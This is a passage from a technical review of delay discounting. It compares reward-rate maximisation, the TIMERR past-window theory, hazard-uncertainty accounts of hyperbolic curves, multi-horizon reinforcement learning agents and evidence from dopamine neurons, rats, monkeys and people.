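Sutlief and colleagues illustrate the theory with a smaller reward of 2.5 units after 2.5 seconds, a larger reward of 5 units after 8.5 seconds, and an outside time of 6 seconds. The agent either has to choose between the two rewards or meets only one, which it can refuse. The table shows what a reward-rate maximiser would do at four outside reward rates.

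| Outside reward per second | Overall rate if it takes the smaller | Overall rate if it takes the larger | Choice between the two | Larger offered alone | Smaller offered alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.294 | 0.345 | Larger | Accept | Accept |
| 0.4 | 0.576 | 0.510 | Smaller | Accept | Accept |
| 0.8 | 0.859 | 0.676 | Smaller | Refuse | Accept |
| 1.3 | 1.212 | 0.883 | Smaller | Refuse | Refuse |

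The paper's figure caption labels the four outside values as amounts of reward, but they fit the four patterns only if they are rates per second. If they were totals for the six seconds outside, the agent would choose the larger reward in the first three worlds and the smaller in the fourth, and would never refuse either reward offered alone.

The larger reward gives 2.5 extra units for 6 extra seconds, or 0.417 per second. The agent should take it when its overall rate is below 0.417, which here means an outside rate below 0.174. The agent should accept a reward offered alone if that reward's rate is higher than the outside rate. The larger reward yields 0.588 per second of delay and the smaller yields 1. At an outside rate of 0.4, the agent accepts the larger reward when it is offered alone but chooses the smaller one when both are available.

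An exponential discounter with γ = 0.99 per second would make the same choices as in the table. It would switch to the smaller reward at an outside rate of 0.136 instead of 0.174, because it also slightly prefers earlier rewards. An observer who ignored outside income might conclude that the agent had become less patient between the first world and the second, even though its discount factor was the same in both.

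### Switching without breaking a plan

Adding the same delay to both options can also reverse the agent's choice. At an outside rate of 0.4, it chooses the smaller reward when the delays are 2.5 and 8.5 seconds. Adding 3.5 seconds before either reward on every trial makes the delays 6 and 12 seconds. The overall rate is then 0.408 with the smaller reward and 0.411 with the larger, so the agent chooses the larger.

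Sutlief and colleagues call this the delay effect and argue that it is not a sign of irrationality. The reversal is static, and the agent does not go back on its choice as the rewards approach. Suppose the agent chooses the larger reward at the start of a trial with the longer delays, and the experimenter lets it reconsider after 3.5 seconds. The remaining delays are 2.5 and 8.5 seconds, as in the shorter trials, but the agent still prefers the larger reward. Its future trials will also include the extra 3.5 seconds, so its time is worth only 0.411 units per second. The 6 extra seconds of waiting are therefore worth 2.47 units, slightly less than the 2.5 units that the larger reward adds. In the shorter trials, its time was worth 0.576 units per second, so the same 6 seconds were worth 3.46 units, more than the larger reward adds.

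When the agent reconsiders, the extra wait counts as part of the outside time. A TIMERR agent that remembers its wait keeps its plans for a similar reason, whereas one with a fixed window forgets the wait and may switch. The recurring agent doesn't need to remember the wait, because every cycle includes it.

An exponential discounter also keeps its plan, unless its estimate of V changes during the wait. The agent doesn't break a plan by choosing differently at different outside reward rates either. It makes the same choice at every encounter within each of the four worlds, and its choice differs between worlds because waiting forgoes a different amount of outside reward.

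Repeated choice can therefore explain hyperbolic curves and static reversals, but not why a person or animal plans to wait and then gives in. Explaining that requires another mechanism, such as forgetting how much time has passed.

### Outside time and the past window

The formulas for TIMERR and for repeated choice have the same form, but τ is part of the environment, and an observer could measure it by timing the gaps between encounters. T depends on the agent's memory, so it can differ between agents in the same environment. An agent with T = τ and a = u would maximise its reward rate, but TIMERR does not require T to equal τ.

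The rates differ as well, because a past window also includes rewards from the option under consideration. Suppose the only reward in the world is 10 units after a delay of 10, with an outside time of 10. The outside rate is zero, but the agent's average over many cycles is 0.5. A reward-rate maximiser values the option at 5. A TIMERR agent with a = 0.5 and T = 10 subtracts 5 for the lost time and then divides by 2, which gives 2.5. Because 0.5 is the overall rate g, the subtraction already accounts for all the reward lost by waiting, and the division counts that loss again. With T = 1,000, the division has almost no effect and the value is 4.95.

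Sutlief and colleagues argue that counting the option's own rewards makes a TIMERR agent too impatient when it chooses between two rewards, and also makes it wrongly refuse rewards offered alone. The example supports the first claim. The second does not follow if a is an accurate average. The overall rate always lies between the option's own rate and the outside rate, so comparing the option's rate with the overall rate gives the same answer as comparing it with the outside rate. The agent wrongly refuses only if its window is unrepresentative. For example, if the outside time were 5 and the window 6, the latest reward of 10 would still be in the window at the next encounter, and the agent would estimate its reward rate at 1.67. It would then refuse an option that yields 1 per unit of delay, even though it has no better alternative.

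Lengthening the gap between trials is a poor way to tell T from τ, because it makes both kinds of agent more patient. In the world with one reward, increasing τ from 10 to 20 raises the reward-rate maximiser's value from 5 to 6.7. It also lowers the average reward rate from 0.5 to 0.33, which raises the value for a TIMERR agent with T = 10 from 2.5 to 3.3. Both values increase by a third. If a is the long-run average, the TIMERR value is the reward-rate maximiser's value divided by 1 + t/T for any τ. Bixter and Luhmann (2013), in *Adaptive intertemporal preferences in foraging-style environments*, varied the delay between trials in an experiment with people, but greater patience after longer gaps would fit either theory.

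A single offer that will not recur better distinguishes a TIMERR agent from one that maximises a discounted return. If the agent has earned nothing recently and expects nothing afterwards, a TIMERR agent still discounts the reward hyperbolically, while an agent that maximises a discounted return discounts it exponentially. This is difficult to arrange with animals, which learn through repetition, but a designer could train an artificial agent on episodes that each contain one offer and end when the reward arrives.

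### What the reviewers questioned

When a reviewer asked how an agent would estimate the outside reward rate in practice, Sutlief and colleagues called this the crux of the matter and left it for future work. This gap is serious for a theory of how brains make decisions, but a reinforcement learning agent need not estimate the outside rate at all. A Q-learning agent's stored estimates of return already include reward from later encounters and outside income, so it can learn choices that follow a hyperbolic-like curve without representing τ or u separately.

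Another objection was that many experiments on discounting take steps to separate a true preference for earlier rewards from opportunity cost and the pursuit of a higher reward rate. Sutlief and colleagues answered, correctly for recurring options, that removing opportunity cost is not enough, because a pure hyperbola remains even when the outside rate is zero. In an artificial agent, the effects of recurrence and time preference can be separated exactly because the discount factor γ is known. With γ = 0.99 and τ = 10, recurrence alone would reduce the value at a delay of 10 to 0.50, and the discount factor lowers it only slightly more, to 0.47.

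Reviewers also noted that the paper does not fit its model to data. It therefore relies on patterns in earlier experiments to support its claim that people and animals discount more steeply than a reward-rate maximiser would, because they give too little weight to time spent outside a pursuit.

The objection most relevant to the hyperbola was that the paper's choice environments are very simple, with the same options repeating in a predictable order. Sutlief and colleagues pointed out that r, t, u and τ can all be averages over varied and uncertain outcomes. They also showed that an agent facing many pursuits can find the best set to accept by dropping, one at a time, those with a lower reward rate than everything else combined. This does not imply that the agent will discount hyperbolically across pursuits with different delays in the same world.

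### When the delay changes from trial to trial

The hyperbola 1/(1 + t/τ) comes from comparing worlds in which the same delay recurs. If delays vary within one world, the delay on any single trial hardly affects the agent's overall rate. The agent should then subtract the same amount g for each unit of waiting, so the value of a reward r after a delay t is r − gt, which falls linearly with t.

In *Humans Can Adopt Optimal Discounting Strategy under Real-Time Constraints*, Schweighofer, Shishida and colleagues (2006) tested 20 people in a task of this kind. On each trial, participants chose between 5 yen after a shorter wait and 20 yen after a longer one. The waits lasted seconds and changed at random from trial to trial. The total time was fixed at five sessions of 210 seconds, so a long wait left less time for later trials. Participants kept what they earned.

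For each participant, the researchers plotted the longer delay against the shorter one and estimated the line along which both options were equally attractive. The line's slope would be 4, the ratio of the two rewards, for a participant who maximised r/(τ + t) on every trial. It would be 1 for an exponential discounter or for a participant who maximised total earnings. The average slope was 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.51 between participants. A more flexible model classed 14 of the 20 participants as purely exponential.

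Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that most participants discounted exponentially because this suited the task. But someone who subtracts a fixed amount g for each second of waiting, and so values a reward r after t seconds at r − gt, would also produce a slope of 1. Like an exponential discounter, they would accept the longer wait if it exceeded the shorter one by less than a fixed number of seconds. With only two reward sizes, the slope cannot distinguish the two rules. The results are good evidence that people do not always discount hyperbolically, but weaker evidence that they discount exponentially.

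TIMERR would give a slope of (aT + 20)/(aT + 5), which lies between 1 and 4. Participants earned 1,840 yen on average, or about 1.75 yen per second. At that rate, a window of 10 seconds would give a slope of 1.7, and a slope of 1.1 would require a window of about 80 seconds. Participants would earn about 145 yen in that time, far more than the 20 yen on offer, so the discounting curve would not be hyperbolic-like.

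The curve an artificial agent shows therefore depends on how the experimenter presents the delays. If an agent with γ near 1 is retrained at each delay, it will produce a nearly hyperbolic curve whether or not it has a past window. If the agent instead learns many delays in one long run, its V is nearly the same for all of them, and its discount rate should rise with delay whenever V is positive. Repeated choice alone could not produce a hyperbolic-like curve in this second case.

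## Uncertain hazards and mixtures of discount factors

Uncertainty about risk can explain a hyperbolic-like curve for an offer that comes only once, which repeated choice cannot. If a promised reward may be lost before it arrives, and the agent doesn't know how great the risk is, the agent's apparent discount rate falls with delay. Mathematically, this is the same as averaging exponential curves with different rates, so the same result appears in agents that combine several discount factors for other reasons.

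### Why an unknown hazard gives a hyperbola

Peter Sozou made the argument in 1998, and Fedus and colleagues brought it into deep reinforcement learning. An agent that knows a constant hazard rate λ should discount exponentially, because a promised reward survives a delay t with probability e^(−λt). An agent that doesn't know λ should average this probability over all the values λ might have. Sozou gave λ an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Integrating over λ from zero to infinity gives

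∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

which is the standard hyperbola.

A case with two possible hazards shows why the discount rate falls. Suppose the hazard λ is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.2 per unit of time. The agent at first expects to lose the reward at the average rate, 0.11. If the reward is still available after 10 units, the higher hazard has become unlikely, and the expected rate is 0.046. After 40 units it is 0.020. The expected rate falls even though the hazard is constant, because rewards that survive for a long time are mostly those that faced a low hazard from the start.

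The discount rate falls with delay under any distribution of hazards, unless the agent is certain of λ, because the average hazard among surviving rewards falls at a rate equal to the variance of λ among them. Only an exponential distribution produces an exact hyperbola. The table compares three beliefs with the same mean hazard of 0.1.

| Belief about the hazard | Survival to delay 10 | Survival to delay 40 | Rate of decline at delay 0 | At delay 10 | At delay 40 |
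|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Uniform between 0 and 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 10% | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| Exponential with mean 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 10% | 5% | 2% |

An experimenter can accidentally produce this effect by averaging several agents' indifference points at each delay. If each agent discounts exponentially but their values of γ differ, the averaged curve is hyperbolic-like.

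The argument can explain discounting in animals and people only if the hazards they face are large enough to produce the discount rates researchers measure. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, mortality alone predicts rates 10 to 100 times smaller. Rewards can also spoil, be stolen or be withdrawn, but researchers have to measure these risks before using them to explain a particular value of k. A fixed distribution of λ also cannot describe a hazard that depends on the agent's actions, as Fedus and colleagues note.

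### What a finite record of losses implies

Sozou's argument does not specify where an agent would get its distribution of hazards. The agent can infer one from a record of past losses, and in this case a finite past does produce hyperbolic discounting.

Suppose an agent has watched for losses over a past window of length T and has seen n of them. With a constant hazard λ, the probability of this record is proportional to λ^n e^(−λT). Suppose also that before seeing any evidence the agent gave each λ a weight of 1/λ, which treats a hazard between 0.01 and 0.1 as no more or less likely than one between 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the two gives a belief proportional to

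λ^(n−1) e^(−λT).

This is a gamma distribution with mean n/T, the observed rate of losses. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the survival probability for any gamma belief. In this case it is

(1 + t/T)^(−n).

With one loss in the window, the hazard agent multiplies a delayed reward by 1/(1 + t/T), which is TIMERR's discounting function for an agent that has recently earned nothing. The two agents would therefore make the same choices. The hazard agent discounts based on the losses it has counted and doesn't need to estimate its reward rate, while the TIMERR agent discounts this way even if it has never lost a promised reward.

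The difference appears when the window changes. In the table, the hazard agent has observed losses at a rate of 0.1 in every window, and the TIMERR agent has a = 0.

| Window | Losses seen | Hazard agent, delay 10 | Hazard agent, delay 40 | TIMERR agent, delay 10 | TIMERR agent, delay 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.39 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

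A longer window makes the TIMERR agent more patient but makes the hazard agent less patient at long delays, because the hazard agent becomes more certain that the hazard is 0.1 and its curve approaches the exponential e^(−0.1t). An experimenter could also distinguish the two agents by cancelling some promised rewards and making up the lost income elsewhere. The cancellations would raise n and steepen the hazard agent's discounting, but would leave a and T unchanged.

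The match with TIMERR at n = 1 also depends on the 1/λ prior. If the agent started by treating all hazards as equally likely, its survival function would be (1 + t/T)^(−(n+1)), which matches TIMERR's curve at n = 0, before the agent has seen any losses. Unlike TIMERR's window, T should count only the time the agent has spent waiting for promised rewards, because a loss can only occur while a reward is outstanding. An agent that spends a tenth of its time waiting needs 100 minutes of experience to have a T of 10 minutes.

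With a short window, the number of losses in the record will vary by chance. If losses occur at random at a true rate of 0.1 and T is 10, the window is empty 37% of the time, contains one loss 37% of the time and contains more in the remaining 26%. The agent doesn't discount at all when the window is empty, and discounts steeply when it contains several losses. Averaged over many such windows, the discounting function is

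e^(−λt/(1 + t/T)),

where λ is the true rate. Its proportional rate of decline, λ/(1 + t/T)², falls from 10% at a delay of zero to 2.5% at 10 and 0.4% at 40. Chance variation in the record therefore bends the average curve here, whereas chance variation in an agent's estimate of its continuation value V did not.

### Combining the record with a fixed γ

An agent with a fixed discount factor would apply both kinds of discounting. If it expects nothing after the reward, it multiplies the reward by

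γ^t (1 + t/T)^(−n),

and the proportional rate of decline is −ln γ + n/(T + t). With γ = 0.99, T = 10 and one loss, the reward keeps 45% of its value at a delay of 10 and 13% at a delay of 40. The rate of decline falls from 11% to 6% and then 3%, and at longer delays it approaches 1%. The curve is hyperbolic-like, and the agent still maximises its expected discounted return.

However, if the designer chose γ to represent the same risk of loss, the agent would count that risk twice. And if the agent has a positive continuation value V that the hazard doesn't threaten, it also loses (1 − γ^t)V by waiting, so the rate of decline eventually rises again.

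A trained agent would acquire such a curve only if the hazard differs between training episodes and the agent can't observe it. The value of a long wait then reflects the average survival probability over all the episodes. An agent with a single fixed γ can learn hyperbolic-like values this way without a built-in window, because the uncertainty is in its environment. If every episode has the same hazard, the agent's value estimates will reflect a survival probability that falls exponentially with delay.

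### Keeping a plan and dropping the evidence

An agent that updates its belief as it waits keeps to its plans. After a time s without a loss, its record covers T + s, and a reward originally due after a delay t now has a survival probability of

((T + s)/(T + t))^n.

As with the TIMERR agent that remembers its wait, the probabilities of all later rewards have grown by the same factor, ((T + s)/T)^n, so their ranking stays the same. A fixed γ doesn't change the ranking either.

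Dropping old evidence can restore reversals. Suppose an agent has T = 8 and saw one loss 1 unit of time ago. It can have a reward of 5 after a delay of 6 or a reward of 8 after a delay of 12, and the same hazard threatens both. The table shows how it values them at the start and after waiting 5 units of time, first if it keeps all its evidence and then if it keeps only evidence from the last 8 units of time.

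| Time waited | All evidence kept: 5 units | All evidence kept: 8 units | Last 8 units kept: 5 units | Last 8 units kept: 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.86 | 3.20 | 2.86 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 4.64 | 5.20 | 4.44 | 4.27 |

The agent with complete evidence waits for the larger reward. The agent with the sliding window switches to the smaller one, because it has forgotten 5 units of earlier loss-free time but still remembers the loss. If the loss had occurred 5 units before the start, it would have left the window during the wait. The agent would then have expected no further losses and valued the rewards at their full 5 and 8 units. A hazard agent can therefore become less patient than it planned to be by forgetting safe time, or more patient by forgetting losses.

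### Learning several horizons at once

A designer can also build the mixture into the agent. The Bellman equation requires the same γ at every step, so ordinary Q-learning cannot learn hyperbolic values directly. It can learn many exponential ones and combine them. Replacing λ with −ln γ in Sozou's integral turns the distribution of hazards into a weighting over discount factors:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1),

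where γ runs from 0 to 1. With k = 1 all discount factors have equal weight. With k = 0.05 the weighting is 20γ^19, which puts 88% of the weight on discount factors above 0.9. The same weights turn exponentially discounted values into hyperbolic ones, provided that all the values describe the same policy.

*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) had already described a model made of many small agents, each with its own γ, which together discounted hyperbolically. Each agent influenced the choice of action separately. Fedus and colleagues instead used one neural network to process the game screen, with a separate set of value outputs for each discount factor, and took a weighted sum of those values.

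A finite set of discount factors can only approximate the hyperbola. With k = 1, an equally weighted average of the discounts from ten evenly spaced factors, from 0.05 to 0.95, is 0.096 at a delay of 9 steps, close to the correct 0.1. At 99 steps the average is 0.0006 instead of 0.01, because even the largest factor gives a discount of only about 0.006. Fedus and colleagues therefore placed more of their factors near 1, but capped the largest one to keep learning stable.

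They first tested the method in Pathworld, where an agent makes a single choice between paths. Path i takes i² steps and ends in a reward of i. In each episode the environment draws a hidden hazard from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and this hazard determines the agent's risk of dying at each step. The expected reward for path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). The multi-horizon agent estimated these values with a mean squared error of 0.002, while agents with a single γ had errors between 0.566 and 2.809.

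An agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the best path. It overvalues paths 4 and 5 by about the same amount (about 2.7 each, when both are worth 2.2), so its ranking near the top is nearly right. Its errors matter more for distant rewards. A reward of 10 after 100 steps is worth 1.67, but this agent would value it at 0.80.

The advantage also depended on a good prior. With k set to twice its true value, the hyperbolic agent's error was 0.493, slightly lower than that of the best single γ. With k set to half its true value, the error was 0.814, higher than that of the best single γ. When the researchers drew the hazard from a uniform distribution with the same mean, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975. Because the agent decides only once, Pathworld cannot test whether it would keep to a plan.

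Fedus and colleagues next added the method to Rainbow, a strong program for learning Atari video games. The hyperbolic version scored better than Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. They then trained a version that learned values for all the discount factors but used only one to choose its actions. It did nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from learning several predictions at once, which gives the network more to learn from the same experience. The Atari results are therefore evidence for learning over several time horizons, but not for hyperbolic choice.

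### Objectives that need a clock

The multi-horizon agent of 2019 uses the same weights at every step. If the weights represent a belief about the hazard, the agent never updates that belief on the evidence of its own survival, so after a thousand safe steps its estimate of the risk at the next step is the same as it was at the start.

Schultheis and colleagues object that a policy of this kind cannot represent how preferences should change over time. In their formulation, the value at time t of a reward due at a later time u includes the factor S(u)/S(t), where S is the survival function. This factor is the probability that an agent that has reached t will also reach u. Unless discounting is exponential, the factor depends on t as well as on the delay u − t, so the best action can change over time even if the rest of the agent's situation stays the same.

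Schultheis and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated investment problem. An agent can spend its income for immediate reward or save it to earn interest later. Early on, when the risk of termination may be high, it spends. Once it has survived for a while, it infers that the risk is lower and starts to save. With exponential discounting, its policy does not change over time. They call the switch a preference reversal, but the agent is still following its original plan, since spending first and saving later was the best plan from the start.

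Schultheis and colleagues also prove that if rewards continue without end and never fall below some positive amount, their total value is finite only if the exponent of the survival function is greater than 1. With the 1/λ prior, this means the agent must have seen at least two losses. An agent that had seen only one would have exactly TIMERR's curve and would assign every such stream an infinite value. Multiplying the survival function by γ^t removes the problem. The method also requires a known model of the environment, and they tested it only on two simulated problems.

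Moghimi and colleagues applied the same correction to multi-horizon learning in 2026. They call the earlier agent's fixed policy "theoretically incoherent", because it starts a new objective at every step. Their agent gives discount factor γᵢ a weight at step t of

wᵢγᵢ^t / Σⱼ wⱼγⱼ^t.

This is also Bayes' rule, if each γᵢ is a possible chance of surviving one step and wᵢ is its prior probability. With equal initial weights on 0.9 and 0.99, the weight on 0.99 rises to 72% after 10 steps and 98% after 40. The factor the agent applies to the next step is 0.945 at the start, 0.965 after 10 steps and 0.988 after 40, whereas an agent with fixed weights would stay at 0.945.

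The justification for these weights depends on what the discounting represents. If it represents a hazard, an agent that has survived should change its weights, because its survival is evidence about the hazard. If it represents a preference for earlier rewards, survival is no evidence about that preference, and the formula commits the agent to the preferences it had at the start. Moghimi and colleagues present their objective in the second way, as a plan made under precommitment.

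They compared the corrected agent with the fixed-weight version on 50 Atari games, training each for 40 million frames with three random seeds. The corrected agent scored higher in 39 games, with a mean improvement of 39.89% and a median of 18.14%. It also did considerably better than an agent that could observe the time but still used the inconsistent objective, so access to a clock does not explain the difference. The corrected agent may do better because it becomes more far-sighted as a game goes on, which should help when only the final score counts. The comparison shows that the corrected way of using hyperbolic weights is better than the fixed-weight way, but not whether either is better than exponential discounting.

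Even the corrected agent discounts hyperbolically only over a limited range of delays. Under true hyperbolic discounting, the discount factor for each additional step approaches 1 as the delay grows, so repeated Bellman updates are not guaranteed to converge. With a finite set of discount factors, the largest one eventually dominates, and the agent discounts almost exponentially at longer delays.

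### Weights that adapt to the task

An agent could learn whichever weights bring in the most reward instead of deriving them from a hazard. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) trained an agent with ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. Nine correspond to horizons that double from 2 to 512 steps, and the tenth has an unlimited horizon. A small network sets the weight of each factor according to the agent's current state, and adjusts the weights so that the combined values predict undiscounted reward.

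The agent learned three grid tasks in sequence. Agents with a single γ had done best with horizons of 16 to 32 steps when collecting 40 scattered items, 32 to 512 steps when reaching a distant goal, and about 128 steps when a large reward would disappear after a time limit. The adaptive agent mostly shifted its weights towards suitable horizons and earned 36 to 40 of the 40 available points in all ten runs. Its weighting was less reliable in the last task, where in five runs it favoured discount factors that had performed worse on their own. The researchers also reset exploration and the learning rate at each change of task, so the agent did not have to detect the changes unaided.

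An agent like this has no fixed discounting function. When the network puts nearly all the weight on one factor, the agent discounts almost exponentially, and when the network spreads the weight across factors, the discounting is hyperbolic-like. Samiei and colleagues measured only rewards and weights, but an experimenter who offered the agent delayed rewards in different states might find a different discount curve in each state.

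### Several discount factors in dopamine neurons

The responses of midbrain dopamine neurons to reward, and to cues that predict it, resemble the temporal-difference error of a reinforcement learning agent. If different neurons used different discount factors, the brain would have the components of a multi-horizon agent.

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested this in eight mice. Each of four odours signalled a different delay before water arrived, of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers recorded 78 identified dopamine neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while the responses of others declined gradually as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted the responses of single neurons better than a hyperbola did. The discount factor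 averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21 across neurons.

This spread is large enough that averaging the neurons' discount curves gives a curve that is clearly not exponential. A neuron one standard deviation below the mean has a discount factor of 0.35 per second, and a neuron one standard deviation above it has 0.77. The equally weighted average of their two curves declines at a proportional rate of 0.66 per second at first and 0.30 per second at a delay of 3.75 seconds. Masset and colleagues propose that hyperbolic-like discounting in a whole animal could arise from this kind of averaging.

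Results from a second task suggested that the discount factor is a property of the neuron rather than the situation. Mice watched a virtual corridor move past and received water about seven seconds after it started moving. Activity rose towards the reward in some neurons, fell in others and changed direction in a few. The researchers could reproduce these patterns by modelling each neuron with its own discount factor. For the 43 neurons they recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated from each task had a correlation of 0.45.

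An earlier study had concluded that single dopamine neurons discount hyperbolically. Masset and colleagues argue that it overestimated the value of an immediate reward because it used responses to unexpected rewards, and those responses tend to be large. Their own evidence does not show that the neurons' discounting explains choice. The mice never chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one, and the neurons' discounting did not correlate with the animals' behavioural discounting, which the researchers measured from the rate of licking before the reward. A reward one minute away, discounted at 0.56 per second, would also have almost no value, so these neurons could not by themselves explain how people discount money over months.

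Research on rats connects these horizons with past windows. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine release in three parts of the striatum, a brain region that helps select actions. The rats poked their noses into ports for sugar pellets, and the chance of a reward shifted between 10% and 90% without warning. Dopamine responses to a reward were smaller when recent rewards had been frequent. The stretch of past experience that best predicted the response was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum, longer in the dorsomedial part and longest in the ventral part.

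The horizon for future rewards appeared to follow the same order. Cues that predicted a pellet a few seconds later produced only weak responses in the dorsolateral striatum, which Mohebi and colleagues attribute to very fast discounting there. A neural network with short, medium and long horizons reproduced the main differences between the regions. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons and presumed striatal projection neurons in behaving monkeys* reports a similar gradient among monkey dopamine neurons, with longer horizons in ventromedial cells than in dorsolateral ones.

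The pairing of short memories with short horizons resembles TIMERR's central prediction, but it holds between brain regions within the same animals, so it does not show that an animal with a longer past window discounts less. The network that Mohebi and colleagues used also discounts exponentially within each region. If the brain combined the three horizons, the result would be a mixture of exponentials, which does not require dividing by the sum of the window and the wait.

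## Tests of the past-window theory in animals and people

TIMERR predicts that an animal or person with a longer past window will wait longer for rewards, and that anyone whose window lengthens will become more patient. Namboodiri and colleagues list 19 observations that agree with the theory, but most don't test these predictions. The hyperbolic curve, the magnitude effect and the sign effect, for example, also follow from maximising reward rate over repeated encounters, which requires no past window. A direct test would require measuring or changing the window and checking whether patience varies with it.

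### Memory, timing and patience

The closest evidence concerns working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. Namboodiri and colleagues suggest that working memory may limit the length of the past window. They cite studies that found a correlation between working memory and discounting. They also cite a study by Bickel and others in which working-memory training made people addicted to stimulants discount less steeply. Finally, they note that people discount less steeply as they grow up, perhaps because their memories last longer.

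But a person with poor working memory could still have a long past window, because a running average of reward takes only one stored number. The training experiment is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed people's memory instead of comparing different people. But the training could also have made it easier for them to compare a small sum now with a larger one later.

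That alternative is plausible because difficulty alone can produce hyperbolic choices. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) found that people valued delayed payments more hyperbolically when their choices were inconsistent, when they were unsure of their answers and when the problem was more complex. TIMERR can accommodate the link with inconsistency, since a short window makes an agent's reward-rate estimate fluctuate. However, participants also did tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay, and the hyperbolic pattern was nearly identical. Neither a past window nor any other penalty for delay can explain the pattern in those tasks.

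A more direct test would put the same people in two environments, one where reward rates change quickly and one where they change slowly, and check whether they discount more steeply in the environment where their past window is shorter. Namboodiri and colleagues cite evidence that people adjust how much weight they give to past outcomes in different environments, which supports the idea that windows adapt. Delayed rewards would have to be equally certain in both environments. Otherwise, people might discount more steeply in one of them because they trusted the promised rewards less there.

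The theory's account of time perception offers another way to measure the window. In a bisection task, a person learns a short and a long interval and then judges which of the two a new interval is closer to. The bisection point is the interval that seems equally close to both. If the two intervals are 2 and 8 seconds, TIMERR puts the bisection point at

(5T + 16)/(T + 5),

where T is in seconds. This gives 4.9 seconds for a window of 100 seconds, 4.4 for a window of 10 and 3.7 for a window of 2. People who discount more steeply should therefore have lower bisection points, and Namboodiri and colleagues cite an experiment by Baumann and Odum that found this. They acknowledge that an earlier model could explain the same result by assuming that impulsive people make larger timing errors.

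One window cannot explain both judgements of intervals lasting seconds and choices about money over months. A person who finds $6 now as good as $10 in 180 days would need a window of at least 270 days, which would put the bisection point at almost exactly 5 seconds. TIMERR allows the window to vary with the task, but then it has to explain why people with short windows for money should have short windows for seconds.

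### Delays after the reward

Many experiments on delayed choice add a wait between the reward and the next trial. If the wait is shorter after a longer delay, all trials can last equally long, and an animal that maximises its reward rate should always take the larger reward. Animals often take the smaller one. TIMERR predicts this because its decision rule includes only the delay before the reward. Namboodiri and colleagues argue that animals learn what follows a cue, and that they have difficulty associating a wait after the reward with their earlier choice.

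Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden studied monkeys' choices in 2013. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* reports that their standard trials lasted 6 seconds, with an average wait of 3 seconds after the reward. In another version, the wait after the reward was the same for both options and was set at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 seconds. The researchers fitted a model in which the monkeys maximised long-term reward rate but could misjudge this wait. In both versions, the wait that best explained the monkeys' choices was shorter than the real wait.

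These results could also come from an animal that judges time correctly. Suppose every trial lasts 6 seconds, and the options are 2 units after 1 second and 3 units after 5. The larger reward gives 0.5 units per second and the smaller gives 0.33. An animal that counts only a quarter of the time after the reward will estimate 0.57 for the larger and 0.89 for the smaller, so it will take the smaller. An exponential discounter will also take the smaller if its γ is below about 0.90 per second, because its choice doesn't affect when later trials begin. A TIMERR agent will take the smaller too, because the larger reward adds 1 unit for 4 more seconds of delay, or 0.25 per second, which is less than the agent earns on average with either option. This is true for any window length, so the agent's choice provides no information about its window.

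Giving both options the same wait after the reward does not easily separate these explanations either. With the same two rewards, an agent that maximises its reward rate should switch to the larger one when the wait exceeds 7 seconds. The animal that counts a quarter of the wait would switch at 28 seconds. A TIMERR agent with a 10-second window that has been taking the smaller reward would switch at about 26 seconds, because longer waits lower its reward-rate estimate and so reduce the opportunity cost of the larger reward. Both would still take the smaller reward at 10 seconds, the longest wait in the monkey experiment. A researcher who fitted the misjudged-wait model to the TIMERR agent would conclude that it underestimated the wait.

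Experiments with cues also fail to distinguish the theories. Namboodiri and colleagues cite experiments in which monkeys took the time after the reward into account when an explicit cue marked it. This fits the view that monkeys otherwise underestimate that time, but TIMERR also allows animals to include it once they can learn it. Unless TIMERR specifies in advance which cues are sufficient, it is consistent with animals either including or ignoring the time after the reward.

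### Foraging and delayed choice in the same animals

If an animal's past window determines its patience, its patience should be related across different tasks. Kane, Bornstein and colleagues compared foraging with ordinary delayed choice in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (2019). In the foraging task, a rat pressed a lever for sugar water and received less with each press. It could instead leave by poking its nose into a port, wait out a "travel time" and start again with a full supply. To maximise its reward rate, the rat should leave once another press would yield reward at a lower rate than its long-run average.

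Eight rats took part in the first four foraging experiments. In one, the supply started at 60, 90 or 120 microlitres and fell by 8 microlitres with each press, and travel took 10 or 30 seconds. The rats correctly stayed for about 1.9 more presses when travel took longer, but on average they made 3.4 presses too many before leaving.

Two of the other experiments suggest that the rats disliked delay itself. In one, doubling all the rewards and delays left the best number of presses unchanged, but the rats stayed for about 1.9 more presses. In the other, presses were 15 seconds apart, and the reward came either immediately or after 3 seconds. The rats left about 2.3 presses earlier when the reward was delayed, although the delay made no difference to their reward rate.

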